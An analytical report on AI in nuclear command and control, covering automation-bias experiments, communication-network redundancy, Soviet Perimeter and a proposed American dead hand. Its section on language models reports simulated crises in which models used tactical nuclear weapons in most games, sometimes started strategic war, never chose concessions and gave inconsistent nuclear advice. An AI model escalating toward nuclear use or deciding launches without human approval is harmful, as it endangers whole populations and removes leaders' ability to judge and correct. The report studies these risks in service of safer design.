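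The survey's description of the source also affected the cadets' answers. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. It is reasonable to trust a tested source more, but the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" source was no more reliable than the other. A program's reputation can therefore make people trust it more even when its answers are no better.

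These results do not establish rates for missile-warning crews. The cadets were students completing a survey that took about 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In a warning center, such an error could mean failing to notice an attack because the software had filtered it out.

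### Software that recommends options

Software can influence a leader's decision without assessing whether an attack is real. In ChinaTalk's discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, suggested that AI could recommend options during a nuclear war. It might identify targets that mattered little to the president's political goal or that another weapon had already destroyed. People would struggle to track this while the president made decisions minute by minute. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wanted AI throughout NC3, particularly in warning and detection, but insisted that the president make the first decision to use nuclear weapons.

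That boundary is hard to maintain if software chooses what the president sees. In Weiner's survey, people were more likely to decline to launch when the list of options included not launching. A program could include that option and still discourage it by ranking it last. The ranking also depends on how the program measures success. If it scores options by how many enemy missiles they destroy, waiting for radar confirmation will always come last, because waiting destroys none. A president who sees only the ranking can't tell whether waiting came last because of the evidence or because of the scoring rule.

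McDonnell and colleagues say that AI decision support could either raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses it, how and for what purpose. This seems right, since the same software could rank options for a quick strike or list reasons to doubt a warning.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, could give this kind of advice. Several studies have tested how they behave in simulated crises.

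In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

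The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began strategic nuclear war | Began strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of 14 because a game against a copy counts twice, so one game changes it by 7 points. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars came from simulated accidents that worsened already extreme choices. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose strategic war once. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing.

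One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This result may not carry over to missile warnings, even though time is always short there too. In Payne's deadline games, a losing player faced certain defeat when time ran out, while a leader who waits out a false warning loses nothing. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

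*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models advise a state in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording, and running each prompt five times, produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its responses and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

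The two studies seem to disagree greatly about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the gap arises because models in Payne's study had repeated chances to use them. A game averaged about 16 turns, and a player with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 27 percent of such games. The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in the task. Payne's models were rivals trying to win a worsening conflict, while Jensen and colleagues' models each gave a single piece of advice. The two studies also used mostly different models.

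For an advisory tool, the inconsistency of the answers is perhaps the more worrying result. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not see this. Models also recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea but in about 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

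There is little evidence on how people would act in the same situations. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players. The closest comparison that Jensen and colleagues describe is a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and others about a conflict between the United States and China. Models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in that game, but it had no nuclear options. The high rates in Payne's games therefore don't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

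These games can show that a model's advice changes with its role, a deadline or the wording of a question, which is a good reason to test it before anyone relies on it. The games can't establish how a president would respond to the advice, and a system built for a command center, with its own instructions and data, might behave differently from the general-purpose models in these studies. More importantly for judging warnings, the games don't test whether a model can recognize a false alarm. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their options didn't include requesting more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain warning.

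### What machines could do better

People also cause false alarms. In January 1978 a Communist Party official visited a Soviet early-warning radar site in the Far East, and its commander demonstrated the system by running the combat computer in training mode. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The commander hadn't told the higher command centers about the demonstration, and the alarm reached the General Staff. According to Podvig, officers canceled it about seven minutes before the supposed missiles would have landed. Software that blocked training data from the live warning network could have prevented this.

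Stress affects even people who decide well. When the alarms sounded in 1983, the officers and technicians in the control room jumped up and looked toward Petrov, who had to shout at them to sit down. He recalled in the Sun Journal that he had "legs of cotton" and was in a stupor before a sense of duty took over. Someone else on that shift might have panicked. A tired officer can also overlook a reading or forget a step in a checklist, while a program runs the same checks at any hour.

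A good program might have given Petrov reasons to doubt the alarm. It could have shown that the sun was in line with the satellite and the missile field, that the picture did not confirm the launches, and that five missiles would be an odd first strike. He worked out some of this himself, but apparently didn't know about the reflected sunlight. For the program to warn him of it, engineers would have had to anticipate the problem, or the software would have had to detect that conditions were unusual. The Soviet Union later changed its software to filter out such reflections and apparently added a satellite with a different view of the American missile fields.

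McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision time and help with de-escalation among the possible benefits of AI. A tool that shows why a warning is doubtful could lead a leader to decide more slowly, even if it delivers its analysis quickly. It would also be open to automation bias, since officers might stop looking for problems it hadn't listed.

### Displays that make people check

Experiments support designing displays that prompt users to check the machine's answer. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the designs that most reduced automation bias encouraged people to question the output and verify it independently. Adding an explanation helped less reliably. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

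A warning system should therefore show the raw evidence along with its score, because nobody can check a score without something to compare it with. Petrov had the satellite picture, and in 1980 American officers could compare NORAD's warning with a direct display of the sensor data. These cases support the idea, although neither was a controlled test. The cadets who followed wrong advice in the easier rounds also had the evidence in front of them, so displaying it is not enough to make everyone use it.

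The experimental evidence for stating uncertainty is less direct. The cadets gave more weight to a source that the survey described as well tested, which suggests that people can take reliability into account. But the survey described the source in general terms and gave no confidence figure for any particular airplane. A warning display would need a well-calibrated confidence figure for each alarm.

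A second assessment helps most if it is independent. One way to ensure this is for an officer to record a judgment from the sensor data before seeing the program's conclusion. The airplane experiments used this order for everyone, so they can't show how much it helps. Running the same program again adds little, because any flaw in what it has learned will affect every run, but rerunning it can expose unstable advice of the kind Jensen and colleagues found.

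A display can show the satellite picture beside the program's score with almost no delay, while a separate team might need several minutes to reach its own judgment. A 30-minute missile flight may leave time for both, but if the flight took 12 minutes, a president who insisted on retaliating before impact would probably have to decide without the team's judgment.

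## Getting a launch order through damaged communications

A president can safely wait for better evidence only if an order sent later will still reach the forces. An order sent after the first warheads land has to cross a network that the attacker has probably tried to destroy. Automation that keeps the network working could therefore give the president more time to decide, even if it doesn't speed up the warning.

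### The routes to silos, bombers and submarines

A launch order normally starts at the Pentagon's command center. If that center is destroyed, the order can come from the Raven Rock bunker in Pennsylvania, Strategic Command's operations center in Nebraska or an E-4B aircraft. Staff turn the president's decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message and send it by several routes. According to Hays, special codes authenticate the message. A crew should therefore be able to check an order however it arrives.

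Land lines and undersea cables connect the fixed sites. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites reach forces around the world and resist jamming. They matter especially to bombers, which may be far from any ground station. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, called satellite communications "vital" for bombers at a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2025 (*Senate Hearing 119-75, Part 7*).

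Submarines are harder to reach because seawater blocks most radio signals. Very low frequency signals can penetrate a short way below the surface, but they need an enormous antenna. The Navy's E-6B Mercury, a modified Boeing 707, trails a long wire to transmit them. The same aircraft can send launch commands to missile silos if the control centers on the ground fail, and it carries a command post with a staff of about 20. During the Cold War the United States also had a missile that would broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to send them, as Cortino and Murphy recount.

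### What threatens each route

| Route | Main threats | Replacement or upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Ground command centers and cables | Blast, electromagnetic pulse, cyberattack | New satellite terminals and a better secure phone network, under way |
| AEHF satellites | Anti-satellite weapons, jamming, cyberattack | Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites, planned for the 2030s |
| E-4B command aircraft | Loss of air bases or tankers, old age | E-4C, in testing since August 2025 |
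| E-6B relay aircraft | Loss of air bases or tankers, long-range air defenses | E-130J for messages to submarines; another aircraft, still in early planning, for the command post |

Blast mainly threatens sites whose location the attacker knows. Many important sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, so a few warheads could do a lot of damage. An electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion, can damage electronics over a wide area and could disable several sites without hitting any. The command aircraft are protected against it, but the commercial lines that the network also relies on may not be.

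Jamming drowns a signal in noise. In March 2026, U.S. Strategic Command held its first tabletop exercise on operating when radio frequencies are crowded or under attack, according to its magazine, *The Triad* (2026). The general in charge said the goal was to learn "what, and who, to ask", which suggests this planning is at an early stage.

Missiles, hostile spacecraft and jamming all threaten satellites. Hays quotes a former Strategic Command chief who called the large missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The same worry applies to any network that depends on a few large satellites.

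A cyberattack might block or corrupt an order, or forge one. Old analog equipment is less exposed to some of these attacks, but Hays sees a growing danger where it connects to newer digital parts. An attacker could also tamper with equipment before anyone installs it. In a speech covered by GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, listed compromised hardware, software and firmware among the main threats.

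### The slow pace of replacement

Gebara (2026) gave Congress the Air Force's account of this work in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*. The Pentagon moved from its 1980s Milstar satellites to AEHF in 2025, about 15 years after the first AEHF launch. The E-4C contractor has the aircraft it needs and has begun several years of testing. Cortino and Murphy expect the E-4C to enter service in the mid to late 2030s.

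The E-6B's two jobs, relaying messages to submarines and serving as an airborne command post, will go to different aircraft. The E-130J will take only the relay job, and in November 2025 the Pentagon assigned the Air Force to replace the command post. With the jobs split, a fault in one type of aircraft would no longer threaten both. The timing is unclear, since Cortino and Murphy expect the E-130J to replace the E-6B in the late 2020s, but the Congressional Research Service says the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038.

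For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for the new communications satellites, $1.8 billion for the E-4C and $1.2 billion for the submarine relay mission. The Congressional Research Service reports that a June 2025 GAO review found possible cost and schedule problems in some NC3 programs.

### What extra routes add

If routes fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

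1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that route i works, and ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the routes. Each term is a route's chance of failing, and the order fails to arrive only if every route fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite, a relay aircraft and a ground transmitter each have a 0.7 chance of working after an attack, and that they fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so the order has a 0.973 chance of getting through, compared with 0.7 for a single route.

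Suppose that a shared fault disables all three routes one time in ten. The chance of the order getting through falls to 0.9 × 0.973, or about 0.88. Adding more routes with the same weakness cannot raise it above 0.9.

| Arrangement | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|
| Three independent routes | 0.973 |
| Three routes, shared fault one time in ten | 0.876 |
| Four routes, same shared fault | 0.893 |
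| Three routes, shared fault one time in twenty | 0.924 |
| Three routes, shared fault one time in ten that spares one of them | 0.946 |

Protecting one route from the shared fault helps much more than adding a fourth route that is exposed to it. An old radio not connected to the new network may therefore be worth keeping, even if it is slow.

### How common software can undo the gain

An electromagnetic pulse can disable several communication channels at once, and so can the failure of a power supply or encryption device they share. Software is a particular worry because identical copies have identical flaws, and one bad update can stop every machine that installs it. Two radios of different designs, by contrast, are unlikely to break down in the same minute.

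Common software is still attractive, because it makes separate systems easier to run as one. The Air Force is well placed to introduce it, since Gebara says it manages about three-quarters of the NC3 network. (He counts more than 150 systems in all, far fewer than the 250 in other estimates, presumably because the counts define a system differently.)

Suppose a program manages all three routes and raises each one's chance of working from 0.7 to 0.8. If the program never failed, the order would get through with a chance of 0.992. But if its failure disabled all three routes, the program would improve on the old arrangement only if it failed less than about 2 percent of the time. If it instead raised each route's chance from 0.4 to 0.5, it could fail about 10 percent of the time before it did more harm than good. Software shared by all the routes therefore has to fail less often to be worth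 adding to a network that already has good backups.

It is also hard to know how often such a program would fail in a war. An attacker who found a flaw would probably save it for the day of the attack, so years of trouble-free service would be weak evidence that the program was safe.

### How reliable communications buy time

A leader who doubts that an order will get through later has a reason to launch before impact. Let q be the chance that a warning is real and A, as before, the chance that retaliation after impact would work. Let V be the value the leader puts on retaliating against a real attack, and C the cost of launching because of a false alarm. If launching at once would certainly work, waiting is the better choice when

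(1 − q) × C > q × (1 − A) × V

The left side is the expected harm from launching by mistake, and the right side is the expected loss from waiting too long. If C and V are equal and A is 0.5, the leader should wait unless the warning is at least 67 percent likely to be real. If A is 0.9, that threshold rises to 91 percent. Most leaders would presumably consider starting a nuclear war by mistake much worse than failing to retaliate, which would raise both thresholds.

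In this comparison, a more reliable network lets the leader wait despite stronger evidence of attack, even if no part of the warning system runs faster. By the time the leader has to decide, the radars may have reported or the predicted impact time may have passed.

A also depends on whether someone with authority survives. In the earlier submarine example, A was about 0.48, mainly because the chance of that was only 0.6. Raising the order's chance of getting through from 0.8 to 0.973 would increase A only to 0.58, and the threshold would rise from 66 to 70 percent. If the chance that someone with authority survives were also raised to 0.9, A would be 0.87 and the threshold 88 percent. Aircraft such as the E-4C are valuable partly because they can protect both the leader and the means of sending the order.

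Waiting also gives staff more chances to send the order. They have only a few minutes before impact, but they may be able to repeat the message for hours afterward. If each hourly attempt had an independent 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of six attempts would succeed is 0.88. Repetition works best against jamming and other temporary interference. It does little when a route's only transmitter has been destroyed, and a relay aircraft can repeat the message only until it has to land.

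None of this protects the missiles in silos, so a president who is determined to use them gains no time.

### Five uses of automation

Officials have suggested several ways AI could help the network, but there is little public evidence that it already does so on nuclear links. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, Strategic Command asked for data scientists and wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Correll said in his speech that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use.

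In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and silo-based missiles, proposed using AI to reroute messages along the fastest and most secure path. He said a human operator couldn't tell which path was safest when signals were going "in 100 different directions" and some of them were compromised. This may not require machine learning, since ordinary computer networks already route traffic around broken links by fixed rules. More importantly, software that sends an order by only one path loses the benefit of having several. It would be safer to use the software's ranking to decide which links to repair or try first, and still send the order by every available route.

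Some related technology has funding. The design of the satellites that will replace AEHF leaves room for AI to manage communications later. Strategic Command is also developing software that models how well transmitters and receivers will perform, given the terrain and enemy threats. That program serves the whole military, though, and an officer who works on it implied that it was not yet "fully capable".

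Using AI to predict equipment failure is also only a proposal for NC3, although the Pentagon already uses AI for maintenance elsewhere. A Space Force colonel told the same panel that software could study past data to plan maintenance and upgrades before something breaks. This is perhaps the least risky of the five uses, because it would help most in peacetime, when engineers have time to check a prediction, and a wrong one might lead only to an unnecessary repair. It would raise the chance that each route is working when an attack begins, but it couldn't predict what the attack would destroy.

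Intrusion detection has the clearest funding. Gebara told Congress that the Air Force was adding advanced cybersecurity programs across its NC3 modernization, but didn't mention whether they used AI. The law also requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 could withstand cyberattacks. Sutton (2026) called for Pentagon cyber defense in general to move from "human speed to machine speed", because operators can spend hours or days working out what an alert means. But on a nuclear network, a program that disconnects any suspicious link could cut off a genuine order because of a false alarm, so it should at least be unable to shut down the last working route.

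In remarks from November 2024 that TWZ quotes, Cotton named the status of his forces among the things that machine learning could help him understand faster. After an attack, that would include which forces had survived. A president who knows that most of the submarines are safe has less reason to hurry. But a submarine that reports its condition by radio risks revealing its position, so software might have to infer its survival from very little data.

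Tools for adapting plans appear to be in development. In October 2024 Cotton said that the command was building AI-enabled tools to support decisions. A month later he said he wanted to offer a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. This could help staff replace a plan that relied on forces destroyed in an attack. If the tools were used before impact, however, the time saved might only bring the deadline forward, so this is the most likely of the five uses to hurry a leader.

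### New openings for cyberattack

Software that manages several routes has to track the condition of each one. An intruder could learn from it which links were working and perhaps shut them down together. The software also brings new suppliers, data feeds and updates, each of which an attacker might use.

Neuman proposed keeping a human in the loop because AI depends on its data, which may be corrupt. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a human couldn't tell which route was safe, since an operator who can't judge the routes can do little to check the program's choice. The operator could still check that the order was genuine.

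Engineers can limit the damage by keeping these tasks separate. If the routing program handles only encrypted messages and has no access to the codes that authenticate them, its failure might stop an order but couldn't create a valid one. A failure would then compromise only the "always" half of the always/never requirement. This separation is consistent with a policy statement in the defense law for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the "validation of communication from command authorities".

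### Links shared with conventional forces

AEHF is certified for nuclear use, but Hays notes that conventional forces have been its main users. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Cotton wanted NC3 systems to work in both nuclear and conventional war. Daily use of a shared system can expose faults that would stay hidden in a network kept for emergencies, and commercial or conventional systems can provide extra routes at a lower cost.

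In a conventional war, a rival might jam or destroy a satellite that carries both nuclear and conventional messages, intending only to disrupt conventional operations. The defender would see part of its nuclear network fail and might suspect that a first strike was coming. It would also be less confident that it could retaliate after impact, just as it had more reason to expect an attack. Pentagon officials have said that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications would be highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service. A satellite reserved for nuclear messages would give a rival less reason to attack it in a conventional war, but the country would have to pay for a second network.

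### Certifying software that changes

Before a system can carry nuclear orders, the Pentagon has to certify that it will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. AEHF and the current missile-warning satellites have this certification. The detailed rules are secret, but Hays says the traditional approach assumes a closed system that officials can examine from end to end. Networks that mix military and commercial satellites don't fit this approach well, and the Pentagon is deploying them faster than it can decide how to certify them.

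Software that learns is even harder to certify, because officials can't easily inspect its rules. As with warning software, they would have to rely on many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a routing program loses fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders, testers would need about 3,000 simulated deliveries without a loss. The result would hold only for the kinds of damage they had simulated.

Frequent updates make the problem worse because a new version may not behave like the one that passed. If developers released a version every month and each needed the full test, they would have to run about 36,000 trials a year. Users of Strategic Command's radio-modeling program can give its developers feedback in weekly meetings, an approach the command praises as faster than the traditional one. That is sensible for a planning tool, but it would be difficult to combine with slow certification.

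Holding back an update is also risky, because the old version may have a flaw that attackers already know about. One compromise would be to certify a small, fixed program that authenticates orders and sends them by every route, and to use newer software only to advise the staff who maintain the network. Developers could then update the advisory software often, and orders could still go out if that software failed.

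## Retaliation that is decided in advance or launched automatically

Even if a damaged network can still carry a launch order, someone must be left to send it. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can have them decide on retaliation in advance, either by authorizing other people to launch under set conditions or by having a machine carry out the decision. The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind.

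### How Perimeter works

Most writers use the names Perimeter and Dead Hand interchangeably for the Soviet system. Strictly, Perimeter is a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders, and Dead Hand is the whole arrangement for retaliating without the leadership, according to a chapter in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019).

In a crisis or after a warning of attack, Soviet leaders would first issue the preliminary command. Podvig says the top political leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to join the call to issue it. They could agree to the command on fairly weak evidence, because it would open the channels for a launch order without ordering a launch. It would also authorize at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.

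*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions for launch. The supreme commander must have authorized this kind of retaliation in advance, sensors must detect seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions on national territory, and the equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the supreme commander. The reserve post can then launch missiles using its own codes.

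The post's crew, deep in a protected bunker, could then fire the command rockets. These fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos can launch when they receive the signal, without any action by their crews. The order can get through even if the attack has cut every cable and destroyed the command posts in between.

The Soviet Union tested the command rockets on November 13, 1984, and American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) explained in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the first was a command rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. The system entered service in 1985.

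### How automatic it was

The 1984 test showed that the rockets could relay an order, but not who would have decided to send one. Blair, who had interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, described an apparatus that forms the launch order by itself once it registers nuclear explosions and a break in communications, leaving a small team only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

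In Podvig's account, people decide whether to retaliate. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea had too little support among the leadership, and the system never operated in that mode.

The 2001 chapter describes another automatic plan, based on a time limit. Leaders could have activated the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched unless leaders sent a stop order within a certain period. This would have let them cancel the response to a false alarm, but officials rejected the plan because the stop order might not have worked. According to the chapter, a false warning followed by a communications failure could have started a war even though no weapon had exploded.

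Petr Topychkanov, in another chapter of Boulanin's collection, describes a different sequence, in which Perimeter requests a yes or no from the General Staff, then from the president's nuclear briefcase, then from any command center of the missile forces, and begins retaliation only if none of them answers. Topychkanov says authorized people can cancel at every stage, so there is always a human in the loop. But the right to cancel is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to approve, because in this version the system launches if nobody answers.

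Podvig's version seems the most credible because it draws on Soviet documents as well as interviews, but the evidence is still thin. The 2001 chapter acknowledges that there is almost no information about the Russian command system. It also relies heavily on a later book by Blair, so some of the agreement between accounts comes from shared sources. Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the bunker crew would have.

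A crew might not be much of a check, either. Officers who have drilled on a checklist may simply follow it once every condition is met. Most Soviet command centers disobeyed the false combat order of the 1970s, which gives some reason for hope, but a Perimeter crew would have lost contact with the people it would normally ask.

### What is known about it today

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian opposition research group, reported on a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* summarizes their evidence, drawn from more than two million procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometers of electrical cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers.

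Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, disputes some of the coverage's conclusion that Russia had reactivated Dead Hand, saying that Russia had never switched it off. He accepts that the upgrade was significant, but sees no sign that the basic principles of the command system have changed. Topychkanov, by contrast, says that Russia froze Perimeter in 1995 and that the commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was working again. The purchases don't show how automatic the system is, because a bunker needs steel and cable whether a person or a computer sends the order.

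### Why it might calm leaders

Perimeter was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on a doubtful warning by making retaliation possible even if they were killed. In the earlier submarine example, the lowest probability was the 0.6 chance that someone with authority to retaliate would survive. Authorizing a crew in a hardened bunker in advance raises that chance without requiring anyone to judge the warning faster.

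In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper, Barrett suggests that the most important audience for the secret system was the Soviet military. Generals who trusted it could accept it as an alternative to preemption or launch on warning. Barrett notes that, for this reason, some Western analysts consider the system less dangerous than launch on warning.

The size of the benefit depends on what Soviet leaders would have done without Perimeter, and experts disagree about that. Topychkanov writes that launch on warning was the main principle of Soviet planning until the end of the Cold War. According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership considered launch on warning and rejected it in favor of riding out an attack, partly because Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough. If Podvig is right, Perimeter mainly increased the reliability of an existing plan to wait. Perimeter also doesn't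 oblige anyone to wait, and since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way.

Leaders also need to believe that enough missiles will survive to receive the order. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In 2018 Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, warned that Perimeter would be ineffective if the United States deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because a first strike might then leave Russia with too little to retaliate with.

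### Britain's sealed letters

Britain's letters of last resort are a simpler way of deciding in advance. Each new prime minister writes a set, which stays sealed in safes aboard the missile submarines. The options are generally thought to include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

The letters have the same purpose as Perimeter, but people carry out every step. The commander can also take much longer to find out what has happened, because the submarine is hidden and its missiles are in no immediate danger. A rival can't know what the letter says, so it can't rule out retaliation even if the prime minister has decided against it.

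This approach suits Britain partly because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines. A letter kept in a missile silo would be of little use if an attack destroyed the silo.

The United States has also relied on delegation. Blair wrote that, at least from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are nearly the same as Perimeter's, but officers, not sensors, interpreted them.

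### How Perimeter could launch by mistake

Barrett used a fault tree to work out how Perimeter could cause a launch when the United States had not attacked. Four things have to be true at once:

- Perimeter exists in working order.
- Russian leaders have activated it during what they see as a crisis.
- It receives false signs of a nuclear attack.
- Its operator lets the launch proceed.

The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. A meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb could account for the explosion, and a cyberattack, criminal activity or a technical fault could account for the lost communications.

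The paper's figures for meteors allow a rough estimate, although Barrett assigns no probabilities. About eight meteors a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. If they fall at random, one should explode within 50 kilometers of Moscow about once every 8,000 years. If Russia activated Perimeter for 30 days once every 50 years, a figure invented for illustration, such an explosion would coincide with an active system about once every five million years. Communications would also have to fail at the same moment.

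A nuclear bomb in Moscow is more worrying because it could satisfy both conditions at once, in which case requiring both would give little protection. In Barrett's scenario, terrorists set off one bomb near Washington and another in the Moscow region during a crisis between Russia and NATO. The Moscow blast trips the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official in the bunker feels the explosion, sees that every launch condition is met and has an hour to decide, but doesn't know about the bomb near Washington. An attack by a third country could look much the same.

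Keeping the system off in calm times is therefore a major safeguard. With the invented figures above, leaving Perimeter on permanently would mean about 600 times as many days on which something could go wrong. But cyberattacks and overloaded networks are most likely to interrupt communications during a crisis, so the days when the system is on are probably more dangerous than average.

### An American proposal with two modes

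In a 2024 article in War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin develop their earlier call for an American dead hand, which they based on the claim that warning times are shrinking. Soon after an election, the president would review a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system.

Machine learning would help interpret sensor data, such as the infrared signature of a launch. Several algorithms of different designs would do each task, and the system would pass on their assessment only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would have to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up from one slice to the next.

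In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and show the president which of his or her earlier choices best fitted the attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would detect inbound weapons, find the closest match among those earlier choices and authorize the response. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, much as Soviet officials had considered doing in the 1980s.

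Lowther and McGiffin say this avoids giving AI the authority to decide. The president would indeed have chosen the response in advance, but in automatic mode the software would still decide whether an attack was really happening and which scenario it resembled. People made these judgments correctly in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

The manual mode is easier to defend. Presidents rarely practice for this decision, and a choice made over several calm afternoons is likely to be better than one made in ten minutes. But much of that benefit comes from the rehearsal, which requires no new software. Seeing the earlier choice could also make it harder for a president to choose differently, especially if the scenarios didn't include waiting for impact as a possible response.

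### Detonation or warning as the trigger

Lowther and McGiffin present their system as serving a purpose similar to Perimeter's. Its automatic mode, however, would respond to a different event.

| System | What triggers it | Who or what decides to launch | Can leaders wait to see whether a warning is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British letters | The commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the government | The commander, guided by the letter | Yes |
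| Perimeter, as Podvig describes it | Nuclear explosions and lost contact with leaders | The bunker crew | Yes |
| Perimeter's rejected time-limit plan | Signs of an attack, then no order to stop | The machine | Only until the time limit |
| Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode | A warning | The president | Yes |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Detection of inbound weapons | The machine, using the president's earlier choice | No |

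A system can make retaliation more certain whether it waits for explosions or launches on a warning. Launching on a warning takes away the time to judge the warning, because the system has to act before impact could confirm it. A system that waits for explosions leaves leaders the whole flight time to investigate, and it won't launch on a false warning alone.

Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would be safer if it waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the president before launching. This version would address decapitation, their strongest argument for a dead hand. But it could no longer launch the silo-based missiles before they were hit, and it would gain little from faster warning.

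### Attacks that nobody planned for

A president can consider only a limited number of scenarios in advance. Suppose planners describe an attack by choosing among four possible attackers, four sizes, five sets of targets and three ways of launching it, and by noting whether the country is already at war. That makes 480 combinations, which the president would need 80 hours to review at ten minutes each.

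The real attack could still fall between the scenarios the president had considered. The president might have chosen a massive response to 300 missiles aimed at silos and no immediate response to a single missile. If 20 missiles appeared, the "closest" choice would depend on how programmers had defined closeness. The software might treat 20 as closer to one than to 300, while a president would probably care more about whether the missiles were heading for Nebraska or for an empty stretch of ocean.

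Some of the most important facts might not fit any category. A rival's leader might call to say that a rogue officer had fired the missiles, or intelligence might suggest that a third country was trying to start a war. A person who heard this could reconsider. The president's views may also have changed since the first months in office, particularly about an adversary with a new government.

### When the algorithms make the same mistake

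Requiring all the algorithms to agree works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three algorithms mistakes 5 percent of serious false alarms for real attacks. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong only once in 8,000 false alarms. But if something they share causes all three to misjudge the same 1 percent of false alarms, that rate rises to about once in 100.

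Marsh counted six serious false alarms in six years. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would have about a one-in-twelve chance of including one. A system in automatic mode throughout would launch by mistake in about one such crisis in 100,000 if errors were unrelated, but in about one in 1,200 with the shared weakness. The real rate could be higher in a crisis.

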